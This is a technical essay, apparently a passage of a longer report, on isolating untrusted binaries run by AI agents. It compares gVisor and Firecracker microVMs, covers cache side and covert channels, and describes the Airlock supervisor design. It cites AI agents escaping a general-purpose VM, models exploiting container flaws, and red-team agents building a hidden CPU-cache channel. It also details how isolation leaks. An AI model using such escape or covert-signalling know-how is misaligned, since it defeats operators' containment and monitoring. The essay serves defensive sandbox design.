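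*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that language models could find and exploit vulnerabilities deliberately added to containers in its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench.

Prompt updates remain essential, but an attacker may learn of a flaw before most users know they have to update. The fix for Copy Fail entered the kernel's public source four weeks before the disclosure, so an attentive attacker could have noticed the flaw there. By 1 May, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) was warning that a working exploit was circulating. OpenAI's researchers advise treating an ordinary account on an out-of-date system as an administrator account if the attacker has enough resources. They recommend adding isolation tools such as gVisor and Firecracker, which give the binary another kernel to use.

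### How gVisor handles a call

gVisor's application kernel, the Sentry, has its own process table, memory management, file system code and network stack. Google's developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors, including nearly all use-after-free flaws.

gVisor has two supported ways to intercept calls. Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, describes the current default, Systrap. Reading a file under Systrap goes like this:

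1. Before the binary starts, gVisor puts a very restrictive seccomp filter and a small signal handler in the process that will run it. It also sets up memory that this process shares with the Sentry.
2. The binary asks to open `/work/data.csv`. The filter stops the call, and the host's kernel sends a signal to the handler.
3. The handler writes the call's number and arguments into the shared memory and alerts the Sentry.
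4. The Sentry looks up the path in its own list of mounts. If it needs a file from the host, it asks the Gofer, a separate process that manages the sandbox's files. The Gofer opens the file and passes a descriptor back.
5. The Sentry records the open file in its own table and returns a number to the binary.
6. When the binary reads from that number, the Sentry makes its own read call to the host and copies the data into the binary's memory.

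The host's kernel never carries out the binary's call. Many calls don't involve the host's files or devices. For example, when the binary requests its process number, the Sentry returns one from its own table, which is unrelated to the host's process numbers. This design also prevents the time-of-check race if the Sentry copies the arguments before checking them.

Systrap also rewrites a common pair of instructions into a direct jump to the handler, which avoids the signal. This resembles zpoline, but here a hostile binary gains little by bypassing or overwriting the handler, because the filter is in the host's kernel, where the binary can't change it, and the Sentry treats anything that arrives in the shared memory as an untrusted request.

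The other method uses KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that controls the processor's virtualisation features. The Sentry then serves as the guest's kernel, and no second Linux kernel boots. KVM performs well on a physical machine but noticeably worse inside another virtual machine, where most cloud customers run their software.

### The second barrier in gVisor

A bug in the Sentry could let the binary take it over, so gVisor restricts the Sentry as well. Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that its filter permits 84 host system calls. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that in the strictest configuration, the Sentry can't open host files or create host sockets. Two optional modes relax these limits for speed: directfs lets the Sentry open host files itself, and host networking lets it create host sockets. An operator who expects hostile code should check that both are off.

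To exploit GhostLock under this arrangement, the binary would first have to take over the Sentry, and the Sentry's filter would then have to permit the vulnerable operation. The Sentry sometimes makes the host's futex call when one of the binary's processes has to wait for another, but the binary doesn't choose the arguments of that call.

Bugcrowd lists gVisor as unaffected by Copy Fail. A better explanation than Bugcrowd's is that the Sentry never passes a binary's system calls straight to the host kernel, so the binary can't reach the host's cryptography interface. Bugcrowd's reason, that gVisor has "no shared host kernel", is imprecise because every gVisor sandbox on a machine depends on the same host kernel. gVisor also doesn't necessarily make private copies of host files, according to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026).

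gVisor also relies on outside rules for network policy, and it doesn't protect against leaks through the processor.

### What gVisor costs

A program running in gVisor can use a kernel feature only if gVisor's developers have reimplemented it. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026), a practitioner's guide, estimates that gVisor's Sentry implements around 200 of Linux's roughly 340 system calls, which is enough for most common tools. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, however, io_uring and two rarer features were missing, and the Sentry recognised only 3 of 10 common device commands. Software that uses unusual hardware or depends on a specialised file system will probably fail.

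gVisor is also easy to recognise. A program that asks for the kernel's version receives `4.19.0-gvisor`, and the kernel log contains jokes such as "Digging up root". For an analyst who wants to see how a suspicious file behaves, that is a real drawback, because the file can detect the sandbox and do nothing.

The slowdown depends mainly on how often a program makes system calls. If interception added 2 microseconds to each call, a large build that makes 20 million calls would need 40 more seconds of processor time, while a video encoder that makes 50,000 would need an extra tenth of a second. Bogomolov chose compilation and video encoding for his tests for much the same reason, since compilation reads and writes many files while encoding mostly calculates.

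Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran a short Python data-analysis script 100 times in each sandbox and traced the calls made to the host. gVisor's Sentry made about 13,000 host calls per run, while Firecracker made about 170, because the guest's own kernel handles the guest's calls. They warn against treating these totals as a measure of security, and the totals don't measure speed either.

gVisor also slows memory-heavy programs because it translates the program's addresses to the Sentry's and then to the host's. In the memory tests of *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), this gave gVisor a lower baseline speed than an ordinary container.

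### How a microVM separates two kernels

A virtual machine gives the binary a real Linux kernel of its own, which the processor isolates from the host's. A processor with virtualisation features has separate host and guest states, each with its own user mode and privileged mode, so the guest's kernel can run most privileged instructions at full speed. When the guest's kernel does something that affects the real machine, such as contacting a device, the processor stops the guest and returns control to KVM in the host's kernel (a VM exit).

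A virtual machine needs two sets of page tables. The guest's kernel controls the first set, which translates a program's addresses into addresses the guest treats as physical. The host controls the second, which translates those into real physical addresses.

Suppose the guest has 512 MiB of memory, at guest physical addresses `00000000` to `1FFFFFFF`. The host has placed this memory at `240000000` and above. When a program in the guest reads address `00405000`, the guest's table translates this to `00012000`, and the host's table translates that to `240012000`.

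A hostile binary that has taken over the guest's kernel can put any address in the first table, for example `30000000`. The second table has no entry for that address, so the access causes a VM exit and reaches no memory. The binary can't edit the second table, because that table is in memory the guest can't address.

A flaw like Copy Fail is much less serious here. E2B's *Not affected by Copy Fail* argues this about the company's own sandboxes, where every guest has its own kernel and its own in-memory copies of files. E2B has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound because the binary could alter only its own guest's copies, and the host deletes the guest afterwards.

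### The monitor and its devices

The guest still needs a disk and perhaps a network card. A host program called the virtual machine monitor imitates them in software. To read from the disk, the guest's kernel puts a request in a queue in its own memory, giving the first block, the number of blocks and where to put the data. The kernel then triggers a VM exit to notify the monitor. The monitor reads the request, checks that the blocks lie within the guest's disk image, reads them from a file on the host and copies them into the guest's memory.

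Every part of this request is untrusted, so the monitor has to copy the request and then check the lengths and addresses in the copy. Otherwise, another of the guest's virtual processors could change the request after the monitor checks it but before the monitor uses it. The same race defeated the system-call wrappers.

QEMU, a general-purpose monitor, can imitate a large range of hardware, including old graphics cards and sound devices. A microVM monitor leaves nearly all of this out. Amazon built Firecracker, the best-known one, for its Lambda service, which runs short functions for many customers on shared machines. Firecracker is written in Rust, a memory-safe language, and offers a disk, a network card, a serial line and little else. Amazon's engineers reported in a 2020 paper that a Firecracker guest could start running application code within 125 milliseconds and needed less than 5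 MB of memory beyond the guest's own, and that one host could start up to 150 guests per second.

Those figures leave out the guest's own memory, which matters more in practice. The default guests in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests had about 490 MB with Firecracker and 530 MB with another monitor, libkrun. A third product, built on Cloud Hypervisor, gave its guest 19 GB. The host doesn't have to supply all of this at once, but a guest tends to keep the memory it has touched, which can help it maintain its speed. In *Locked In, Leaked Out*, a Firecracker guest kept its speed as neighbouring guests used more memory, because it no longer needed more from the host, while an ordinary container slowed down under the same kind of load.

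Snapshots can shorten a guest's startup. The operator boots a guest once, installs the tools, saves its memory and processor state, and restores a copy for each job within milliseconds. The operator must take the snapshot before any untrusted code or secret enters the guest. Each copy also needs fresh random numbers, since all copies start with identical memory.

### What the monitor itself may do

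If a hostile guest takes over the monitor, it gains the monitor's rights on the host. A careful design therefore confines the monitor like any other untrusted program. Firecracker applies a seccomp filter to each of its threads, and its companion program, the jailer, can run it under an unprivileged user account with an almost empty view of the file system.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared how five engines use the host's kernel. The middle column shows how many different host calls each engine made during the Python test.

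| Engine | Different host calls made | Host calls its filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | 62 | No filter in the product they tested |
| gVisor | 41 | 84 |
| Firecracker | 13 | 55 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size not measured |
| libkrun | 25 | No filter |

For a hostile binary, the last column is more important, because an attacker who controls the monitor will use every call that the filter permits and not just those that a normal job needs. (The container product they tested starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which switches off the default filter. An ordinary Docker container would do better.)

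libkrun is a library that lets another program start a microVM, so it is easy to build into a developer's tool. It leaves confining the monitor to the operator, and the product in the test didn't do so. No one has published a vulnerability in libkrun, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to count that in its favour, because they found no continuous automated testing and no academic study of it either.

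Kata Containers runs each container in its own virtual machine while keeping the usual container tools. A team that already uses Kubernetes can adopt Kata without changing its container images. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) reports that Kata takes longer than Docker to start a container. Kata can use several virtual machine monitors, including QEMU and Firecracker, and how much device code a guest can reach depends on the monitor.

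### Flaws in virtual machine monitors

In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that an AI agent had broken out of a general-purpose virtual machine. The agent did not break out of Firecracker, but it did make the Firecracker host lock up.

The flaws that Trail of Bits lists are in four components, and each has its own remedy:

- KVM had errors in how it keeps track of a guest's memory mappings. This code runs in the host's kernel, so the remedy is to update that kernel quickly.
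- QEMU had errors in its imitation of devices and firmware memory. A monitor with fewer devices avoids most flaws of this kind. One of the QEMU flaws was unusable simply because the guest had no display.
- libslirp, a library that gives guests a network connection, mishandled certain packets. A guest with no network device never uses it.
- CUPS, a print server on the host, had a flaw that a guest could reach over its network connection. The host's access-control rules limited what the flaw exposed, but it is safer to keep guests away from the host's services altogether.

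Some of the fixes already existed but had not reached Debian 12, the older release on the test machine, partly because nobody had labelled them as security fixes. An operator who installs only security updates would have missed them.

Products built on these monitors can fall behind too. In May 2026, the self-hosted version of E2B still used a Firecracker build it had adopted 399 days earlier, and the product built on Cloud Hypervisor was more than 15 months behind. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the monitors' developers usually publish a fix on the day they disclose a flaw. For an operator, the version inside the product matters more than how quickly the developers publish fixes.

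Default settings can also undo some of the benefit. The Cloud Hypervisor product let ordinary programs in the guest use nested virtualisation, which allows a guest to run its own virtual machines. The host's KVM then has to support a second level of guests, which exposes more of its most complicated code. Few agent jobs need nested virtualisation, so it should be off.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs compared

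| | Ordinary container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must defeat | The host's kernel, through any permitted call | The Sentry, then the host's kernel through the Sentry's calls | KVM directly, or the monitor and then the host's kernel |
| Main code in the TCB | Host kernel and container engine | Host kernel, Sentry and Gofer | Host kernel with KVM, and the monitor |
| Start-up | Starts a process | Starts a few processes, with no kernel to boot | Boots a kernel, or restores a snapshot |
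| Memory | What the program uses | The same, plus the Sentry and Gofer | Up to the guest's full allotment, plus the monitor |
| Compatibility | Nearly all Linux software | Most software, but not features that gVisor lacks | Nearly all Linux software |
| Graphics processors | Through the host's driver | Selected requests to NVIDIA's host driver | None with Firecracker; Cloud Hypervisor can hand over a whole card |

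Giving the binary access to a GPU weakens the boundary in the first two columns, because the binary's requests reach a large driver in the host's kernel. Assigning a whole GPU to one guest avoids this, but the host must then restrict which memory the GPU can access, and no other job can use the GPU until the guest releases it.

The microVM column lists two ways to attack. Every VM exit goes to KVM first, so a guest can reach KVM's code without involving the monitor. The 55 system calls Firecracker is permitted to make are therefore only part of what a hostile guest can reach.

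### Does it have to be hardware virtualisation?

Many practitioners now hold that hostile code should run only in a virtual machine. The security company Depthfirst declared in 2026 that containers are no longer a security boundary, and experts cited by Cybernews recommend microVMs. shayon.dev rates microVMs above gVisor because the processor enforces their boundary. *SideKernel* similarly argues that a binary in a microVM can't reach the host's kernel in the ordinary way, so it has to break the monitor first. It also cautions that security depends on the implementation as well as the design.

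gVisor's developers object to the idea that the hardware decides the matter. In *Security Model* they point out that a virtual machine may expose device code in the host's kernel that is more complicated than a simple system call, and that operators often run the monitor without confining it. gVisor can use the same virtualisation hardware through KVM, and it imitates no devices. They compare relying on virtualisation hardware to judging a car's safety by its type of body. (Elsewhere in their documentation, they call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, so the two camps are closer than this comparison suggests.)

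The evidence from 2026 supports gVisor's developers on the narrow point. QEMU, KVM and libslirp all had serious flaws, and the engines in the table of host calls differ greatly in how they confine their monitors, even though three of them use the same hardware features. The claim that a binary "runs in a virtual machine" is therefore too vague to rely on. gVisor also gets continuous automated testing with malformed input, and none of the three microVM monitors had public testing of this kind.

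gVisor may still be weaker than a well-built microVM, because its Sentry has to imitate hundreds of system calls with complicated behaviour, while Firecracker imitates a handful of simple devices. A mistake in either is dangerous, but the Sentry has more room for mistakes. It is written in Go, which removes many memory errors but not logic errors, such as forgetting a permission check. Nobody has published a test in which equally capable attackers spend equal effort on both, so this comparison is based only on their designs.

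For a hostile binary on a machine with virtualisation support, a Firecracker-style microVM is a better default than gVisor. It should run on a recent host kernel, with a confined monitor and only the devices the job needs. It also runs almost any Linux program, which helps when nobody knows what the binary needs. gVisor is the better choice on a rented virtual machine without nested virtualisation, where Systrap still works, or for many short jobs that would each leave most of a guest's memory unused.

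An operator can also combine the two by running gVisor with Systrap inside a microVM, though gVisor makes system calls slower and lacks some features. To reach the host, the binary would usually have to take over the Sentry, gain control of the guest's kernel through the few system calls the Sentry can make, and then break KVM or the monitor. These components share little code, so a single flaw is unlikely to compromise all of them.

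## What can still leak when the processor is shared?

Running gVisor inside a microVM puts several barriers between a hostile binary and the host's kernel, but the binary still shares a processor with other programs. Their activity affects how quickly the binary's instructions finish, and the binary can measure the difference. It can do this without making system calls, so filters, mounts and firewalls don't prevent it.

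Native code suits this kind of measurement because it can use precise timers and cache instructions and choose exactly which addresses to access. Cloudflare bans native code from Workers partly because of those timers and instructions.

### How a cache can reveal a secret

A processor takes roughly 100 nanoseconds to read from main memory, long enough to execute hundreds of instructions. To avoid the wait, it keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. It copies data in blocks called cache lines, usually 64 bytes long. Each core normally has its own small caches and shares a larger one with the other cores. When part of a cache is full, new data replaces old data.

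Suppose a program uses a secret number from 0 to 15 to look up an entry in a table, and each entry fills one cache line. If the number is 9, the processor loads entry 9, which pushes out whatever another program had in that part of the cache. When the other program next reads its own data, the read of the evicted data takes 100 nanoseconds and the rest take 10, so it can infer that the secret was 9. Page tables can't prevent the leak, because each program touches only its own memory.

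Other activity on the machine also pushes data out of the cache, so a single measurement is unreliable. But if the program keeps using the same secret, the attacker can average many measurements, so this noise slows the attack without stopping it. If single measurements have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent ones has a standard deviation of σ/√n. When σ is ten times the difference the attacker wants to detect, averaging 100 measurements reduces the standard deviation to the size of that difference, and averaging 1,600 reduces it to a quarter of that size.

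Well-written cryptographic software avoids the problem by making the same memory accesses whatever the key is. Few other programs take this trouble.

### What speculative execution adds

Speculative execution can leak data that a program's own checks should keep it from reading. Before reading an item from a list, a program should check that the item's position is inside the list. If the check depends on a value that hasn't arrived from memory, the processor predicts the result from earlier ones and carries on instead of waiting. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the work and takes the other path, but the cache lines it loaded stay in the cache.

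A program that correctly checks for the end of a list may therefore still read past it briefly, and the value it reads can determine which cache line the processor loads next. Attacks that exploit such wrong predictions are called Spectre attacks. The core bases its predictions on records of earlier decisions, which other programs on the same core can influence. A related group of attacks, microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), reads leftover data from small buffers inside the core.

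The same problem limits what a verifier can prove about software fault isolation. A proof that each instruction stays within its region normally doesn't cover instructions that the processor starts and then discards.

### Side channels and covert channels

A program leaks its secret by accident through a side channel, but deliberately through a covert channel. The sender in a covert channel varies its use of the hardware so that a second program can read a message from the timing. In Lampson's example, the sender alternates between heavy and light use of the machine.

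Covert channels are usually faster because the sender can choose a clear signal and repeat whatever gets lost. *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (2026) compares two on a cache design that compresses its contents. A standard method carried about 220 kilobits per second and a new one that exploits the compression about 2.9 megabits, both with roughly 1 percent of the bits wrong. Even at the slower rate, sending a 256-bit key would take about a millisecond. Rates may well be lower between two virtual machines, which the comparison did not test.

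OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents in separate microVMs could signal to each other through shared hardware when asked to, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*. The article also mentions a 2017 paper that demonstrated a covert channel between two virtual machines on Amazon's cloud, fast enough to carry an SSH connection (an encrypted login session).

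Side channels and covert channels call for different precautions. A side channel is a danger whenever a hostile binary runs beside a program that handles a secret. A covert channel needs two cooperating programs, and it helps the attacker only if the receiver can do something the sender can't, such as use the network. An operator can avoid the covert channel risk by never running an untrusted job that has private data at the same time and on the same machine as one that has a network connection.

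### Leaks between Firecracker microVMs

Amazon's stated aims for Firecracker include protection against covert channels. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues tested this protection in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (2023) by running published attack programs on a server with an Intel Skylake 4114 processor. They compared results on the host with those inside a microVM and, where possible, between two microVMs. Their attacker did not control the guest's kernel, so an ordinary hostile binary would be in the same position.

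Many of the tests concerned simultaneous multithreading (SMT), in which two threads run at once on one core and share its caches, buffers and prediction records. Amazon recommends turning SMT off on Firecracker hosts, and doing so stopped most of the MDS attacks in one collection.

Turning SMT off did not stop one attack from Medusa, another MDS family. The attack leaked data between microVMs but didn't work on the host without them, probably because of how virtual machines translate memory addresses. A host kernel setting that clears the core's buffers when it switches programs did stop it, but Amazon's recommendations left that setting out. Most Linux distributions enable the setting by default, so many operators would have had the protection without knowing they needed it.

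One kind of Spectre attack also leaked data between two microVMs with all the recommended defences on. It worked even when the microVMs took turns on a single thread, so turning SMT off would not stop it. Another kind leaked only when the microVMs ran at the same time on a core's two threads. A Linux bug probably caused this second leak by switching off the relevant defence whenever another defence was on.

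These results show that a microVM adds almost no protection against such attacks beyond what the processor and the kernels provide. They don't show how fast a real attacker could steal data, because Weissman and colleagues give no leak rates and made the Spectre tests between microVMs easier by turning off address randomisation, which normally hides where a program's code sits in memory. Amazon agreed that Firecracker depends on processor updates and secure kernels for this protection, and planned to revise its recommendations. It also said it uses further measures to protect its own services.

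One Spectre variant in the study leaked only within a single process. It doesn't threaten separate virtual machines, but a sandbox that shares a process with the host's secrets, as Secpoline and most WebAssembly engines do, remains exposed to it.

### Newer leaks across the boundary

Weissman and colleagues concluded that the host's kernel was probably well protected, because Linux takes precautions each time control returns from a guest. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich found that these precautions didn't cover the virtual machine monitor. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page, Linux cleared the prediction records when it switched between processes, but the monitor can start running after a VM exit without such a switch. The guest's records therefore remained and could make the processor mispredict while it ran the monitor.

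The attack, VMScape, read memory from the QEMU monitor at 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*. At that speed, reading a gigabyte would take about a year, but reading a 32-byte key takes one second once the attacker has found it. SC Media reports an accuracy of 98.7 percent and a success rate of 43 percent. The flaw affects AMD's Zen processors and several generations of Intel's, including Alder Lake and newer.

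Linux now clears the prediction records before the monitor runs. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) describes this as an application of existing defences. The typical slowdown is about 1 percent, according to *VMScape Spectre-BTI* on the Linux news site Linux Adictos. If SMT is on, some processors need a second setting that separates the predictions of a core's two threads. Operators should also keep credentials out of the monitor's process, since the guest is more likely to be able to read that memory than any other.

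Researchers have also found leaks through other shared parts of the machine:

- Processors adjust their clock speed to the work they are doing. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024) shows that these changes can help identify what is running, and that Firecracker microVMs don't prevent this.
- The host's kernel keeps recently read files in memory, so a second read is faster. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* reports that one sandbox can use this to detect what another has read, if both use the same files or disk image on the host. gVisor and virtual machines weaken the signal without removing it. In one test, the timing revealed meaningful details of what a web application with a database was doing.
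- *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a channel between separate graphics processors in one computer. They don't share a chip, but they do share the host's memory.

A simple fix for the file leak is to give each sandbox its own copy of the disk image. Ten sandboxes with a 2 GB image would then need 20 GB of disk instead of 2 GB, and the host would have to cache each copy separately.

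### Which defences close a channel

A defence closes a channel completely only if it removes whatever the two programs share. Otherwise it slows the leak, which Lampson accepted as a fallback. A slow leak may still expose an encryption key. At one bit per second, a ten-minute job can leak 600 bits, more than two 256-bit keys. To stop the job from leaking one whole key, the rate would have to stay below about 0.43 bits per second.

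| Defence | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and kernel updates | Close or narrow the particular flaws that they address, but not ordinary cache timing | About 1 percent for VMScape; other fixes can cost much more |
| No shared core between tenants | Closes channels through a core's own caches, buffers and prediction records | Cores stand idle when their tenant has no work |
| Cache partitioning | Closes the channel through that cache if the division is complete | Each tenant has a smaller cache |
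| Coarser clocks | Slow the attacker | Programs that need exact times fail |
| One tenant per machine | Closes hardware channels between tenants inside the machine | Spare capacity goes unused |
| Separate hardware for the binary | Closes channels to secrets through the processor and memory | A second machine, and slower transfers to it |

Turning SMT off stops tenants from using the same core at the same time, but they can still take turns on it. It also reduces the processor's capacity by up to 30 percent, according to earlier work cited by Weissman and colleagues. To close the channel, the operator has to reserve whole cores for each tenant, even while the tenant's job sleeps. SMT can then stay on, because both threads on a core belong to the same tenant. *Tyche* (2025), a paper on isolation in the cloud, cites a 2024 design that reserves cores this way for confidential VMs.

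Even then, the cores share the large cache. Partitioning gives each tenant a fixed part of it, so that one tenant's data can't push out another's. *Analysis of Root Causes and Defense Strategies for Attacks on Microarchitectural Optimizations* (2022) lists CATalyst, a partitioning system built for cloud machines. The slowdown depends on how much data a program reuses. With a 32 MB cache split four ways, a program that repeatedly uses 6 MB would hardly slow down, while one that uses 20 MB would repeatedly have to fetch much of it from memory. Partitioning also has to cover every component that handles the cache's traffic. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel* cites a 2026 attack on the cache partitioning in NVIDIA's graphics processors.

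Coarser clocks are the weakest defence in the table. If a fast read takes 10 nanoseconds and a slow one 100, a clock that ticks once per microsecond can't distinguish them, but it can distinguish a thousand fast reads, which take 10 microseconds, from a thousand slow ones, which take 100. The attacker can also use a different clock. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) covers leaks that an attacker measures with a timer elsewhere in the cloud, and cites earlier work on building precise timers from ordinary instructions. A sandbox with no network at least removes the remote timer.

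Giving each tenant its own machine may not protect the tenant from a hostile binary, because the tenant's agent, supervisor and credentials may all be on that machine, and those are the secrets an attacker is most likely to want. It is better to separate the machines that handle secrets from the machines that run hostile code. A machine that runs hostile code needs no credentials if it receives its files before the run and returns its results over a narrow channel. The binary can then measure everything around it without learning anything valuable except the job's own data.

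A developer with only one computer can't do this. For code that is probably harmless, an up-to-date kernel and processor are a reasonable compromise, since most of these attacks take considerable skill and yield little data. Someone who expects a file to be malicious should run it on a spare or rented machine.

### Airlock: a separate confidential VM for the supervisor

When OpenShell's agent and supervisor run in containers that share a kernel, a hostile binary that takes over the kernel also controls the supervisor. *Airlock*, a November 2026 paper by Abdollahi and colleagues, puts the agent and supervisor in separate confidential VMs.

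The host's kernel can read all of an ordinary virtual machine's (VM's) memory. In a confidential VM, the processor and a small layer of trusted firmware prevent this. Airlock uses Arm's version, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), in which the firmware controls each confidential VM's second set of page tables. The host still decides when each VM runs and how much memory it gets.

The agent's virtual machine has no disk or network card of its own. It has only a file device and a socket device, and the supervisor's virtual machine serves both. When a program in the agent's virtual machine reads a file, the request takes this route:

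1. The agent's kernel writes the request into a region of memory that only the two virtual machines can access.
2. It asks the firmware to alert the supervisor's virtual machine, which the firmware does without involving the host.
3. The file server there works out which file the path leads to, refuses links that lead outside the permitted folder, and checks the policy.
4. It records the decision, reads the file and puts the contents into the shared memory.

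Network requests follow OpenShell's usual steps, except that the supervisor opens the real connection through a network card that the host has handed over to its virtual machine.

Abdollahi and colleagues assume the attacker controls everything in the agent's virtual machine, including its kernel, as well as the host's operating system and monitor. They trust the processor, the firmware and all the software in the supervisor's virtual machine, and they assume the user has chosen a sensible policy.

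Under these assumptions, a binary that compromises the agent's kernel still can't open a forbidden file on the supervisor's disk, connect to an unlisted site through the supervisor, read the stored credentials, or alter the log. If it finds another route to the network, it won't have the user's credentials. If the supervisor's virtual machine is also compromised, the policy and credentials are no longer protected, but most of the earlier log survives because Airlock copies it to an append-only ledger on Microsoft's cloud. File records from the last few seconds may be missing.

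The weakest part of this arrangement is probably the amount of trusted software. The supervisor's virtual machine runs a full Linux kernel, and by default that kernel itself processes the socket traffic from the agent's side. A bug in the code that handles this traffic could give the binary control of the supervisor. The binary has much less to attack here than the hundreds of system calls a container exposes, but a successful attack would be just as bad.

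Airlock also protects the supervisor better than it protects the host. The host's monitor still emulates a few device registers for the agent's virtual machine, and a flaw in that code could let the binary escape to the host. The binary could then reach the user's ordinary files, though not the supervisor's memory. A defender who keeps anything valuable on the host still needs a well-confined monitor.

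### What Airlock costs

No processor with CCA was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues built Airlock. They used an emulated processor to check that the design works, and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board. The board lacks CCA's features, so software imitates them.

| Measurement | Comparison | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to the other virtual machine and back | 38.5 µs through the host | 9.9 µs |
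| 64-byte message and reply | 35.3 µs within one virtual machine | 30.9 µs |
| 256 KB message and reply | 171.8 µs within one virtual machine | 374.5 µs |
| Socket throughput | Within one virtual machine | 51 to 70 percent lower |
| Average agent task | 85.7 s with unmodified OpenShell | 91.4 s |

Most file operations lost at most 14 percent of their speed. Small writes that had to reach the disk before the program continued had 35 percent lower throughput, which would affect databases.

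Even after the loss of socket throughput, the remaining 4 to 13.5 gigabits per second is faster than most internet connections. The agent tasks took only 7 percent longer because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Local work alone took 33 percent longer, which may be partly because the agent had two virtual processors under Airlock and three in the comparison. Copying the log to the ledger added another 4 percent, mainly because each new encrypted web connection waits about a quarter of a second until its record is safe.

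Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are approximations until CCA processors arrive. They base their security claims on an analysis of the design and report no attempts to attack it. An attack on the board would have tested the imitation rather than Arm's hardware.

### What Airlock leaves open

Airlock reduces the contact between the agent and the host, but some covert channels remain. Each time the agent's virtual machine uses one of the imitated device registers, the host can observe the value and the time. A binary that cooperates with a program on the host could encode a message in either. It could also use the caches, the processor's performance counters or competition for other shared hardware. Current Arm interrupt controllers also let the host detect that a signal is being sent between the two virtual machines, but the next generation should hide this.

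The supervisor is also exposed to side channels, because it handles credentials on the same processor as the binary. Confidential VMs prevent the host and other guests from reading the supervisor's memory directly, but alone they don't stop them from timing its work. Reserving separate cores for the supervisor would help, though it would normally still share the last-level cache and memory with the binary.

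Airlock does not guarantee protection against denial of service or the misuse of permitted services. The host can delay or stop either virtual machine at any time. As with OpenShell, a hostile binary can post stolen files to any code repository the policy lets the agent write to, though an investigator could find the connection in Airlock's log.

Abdollahi and colleagues suggest moving the supervisor's work to a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor and memory. NVIDIA is promoting a similar arrangement, called Sentry, for its BlueField-4 cards. The credentials would no longer pass through the processor that runs the binary, which would remove the cache and prediction channels between the supervisor and the binary. The supervisor would still have to answer the binary's requests, and its response time can depend on what it is doing.

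## What would a complete arrangement look like, and how near are today's agent systems?

Suppose an agent has to analyse a 40 MB file of sensor readings, and the only program that can read the format is a statically linked Linux binary from an unknown website. The agent needs a table of 10,000 rows, each with a sensor number, a time and a reading. This is an easy case because the program includes its own libraries and needs only its input file.

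### One job from start to finish

**Admission.** The agent sends a supervisor a request that names the program, the data file and the expected columns. The supervisor copies both files, checks their sizes and records their hashes. It doesn't examine the binary with complex tools, because a hostile file can exploit bugs in the tool that parses it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an earlier problem caused by reading untrusted input too soon. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a command hidden in those settings could run before the user answered.

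The supervisor treats the program as hostile because nobody can vouch for it. The agent can't request a lower level of isolation, since an attacker may have steered it. A virus scan is optional. No later step relies on its result, so the job continues if the scanner is down. If the supervisor can't write the first log entry, it refuses the job.

**Boundary.** The program runs in a Firecracker-style microVM on a machine that holds no credentials. If that machine lacks virtualisation support, the supervisor sends the job to one that has it, or refuses to run it. An operator may decide in advance that gVisor is good enough for certain jobs. The supervisor shouldn't switch to gVisor on its own when a microVM fails to start, because anyone who could cause the failure could then choose the weaker boundary.

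The guest boots from a small read-only disk that contains a kernel, a startup program, the binary and a copy of the data. The guest needs no shell, compiler or shared libraries. A second disk provides 500 MB of scratch space. If the host can't attach the first disk as read-only, the guest doesn't boot.

**Network.** The guest has no network device. The supervisor checks the finished configuration for a network card left in the template and refuses to boot the guest if it finds one. If the program won't run without a connection, the job fails. A person can then approve a new job with a different policy, but the supervisor never loosens the policy of a job that has already started.

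**Quotas.** The guest has one virtual processor, 1 GB of memory and five minutes to run. A cgroup limits the virtual machine monitor to 1.25 GB, which leaves some room for the monitor's own memory. The supervisor writes each limit, reads it back, and stops the job if one is missing.

**Execution.** The monitor applies its own system-call filter before it boots the guest, and exits if the filter doesn't load. The supervisor starts its timer outside the guest. If the guest doesn't report within 30 seconds that it is ready, the supervisor kills it.

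The guest returns the result table over a local channel, and the supervisor reads at most 1 MB. At about 40 bytes a row, the table should take up 400 KB. A parser in a second sandbox accepts only three numeric columns. If the parser rejects the output or crashes, the agent receives a fixed error code. The agent never receives the raw output, even for debugging.

A valid table can still carry hidden information. If each reading takes eight bytes, 10,000 of them can encode 80,000 bytes of anything the program has read. The agent should therefore keep the table as confidential as the data file.

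**Destruction.** The supervisor stops the monitor, waits until the cgroup is empty and deletes both disks. If it can't confirm all three steps, it takes the machine out of service until somebody rebuilds it.

**Record.** The log is on another machine and lists the hashes, the policy, the kernel and monitor versions, any limit the program reached, and how the run ended. If the supervisor can't write the closing entry, it does not release the table.

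The supervisor has to keep this record itself because a virtual machine also hides the program from the host's security software. Companies noticed this with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine. Their monitoring tools showed only an opaque hypervisor process. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

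### What contest judges and malware analysts can assume

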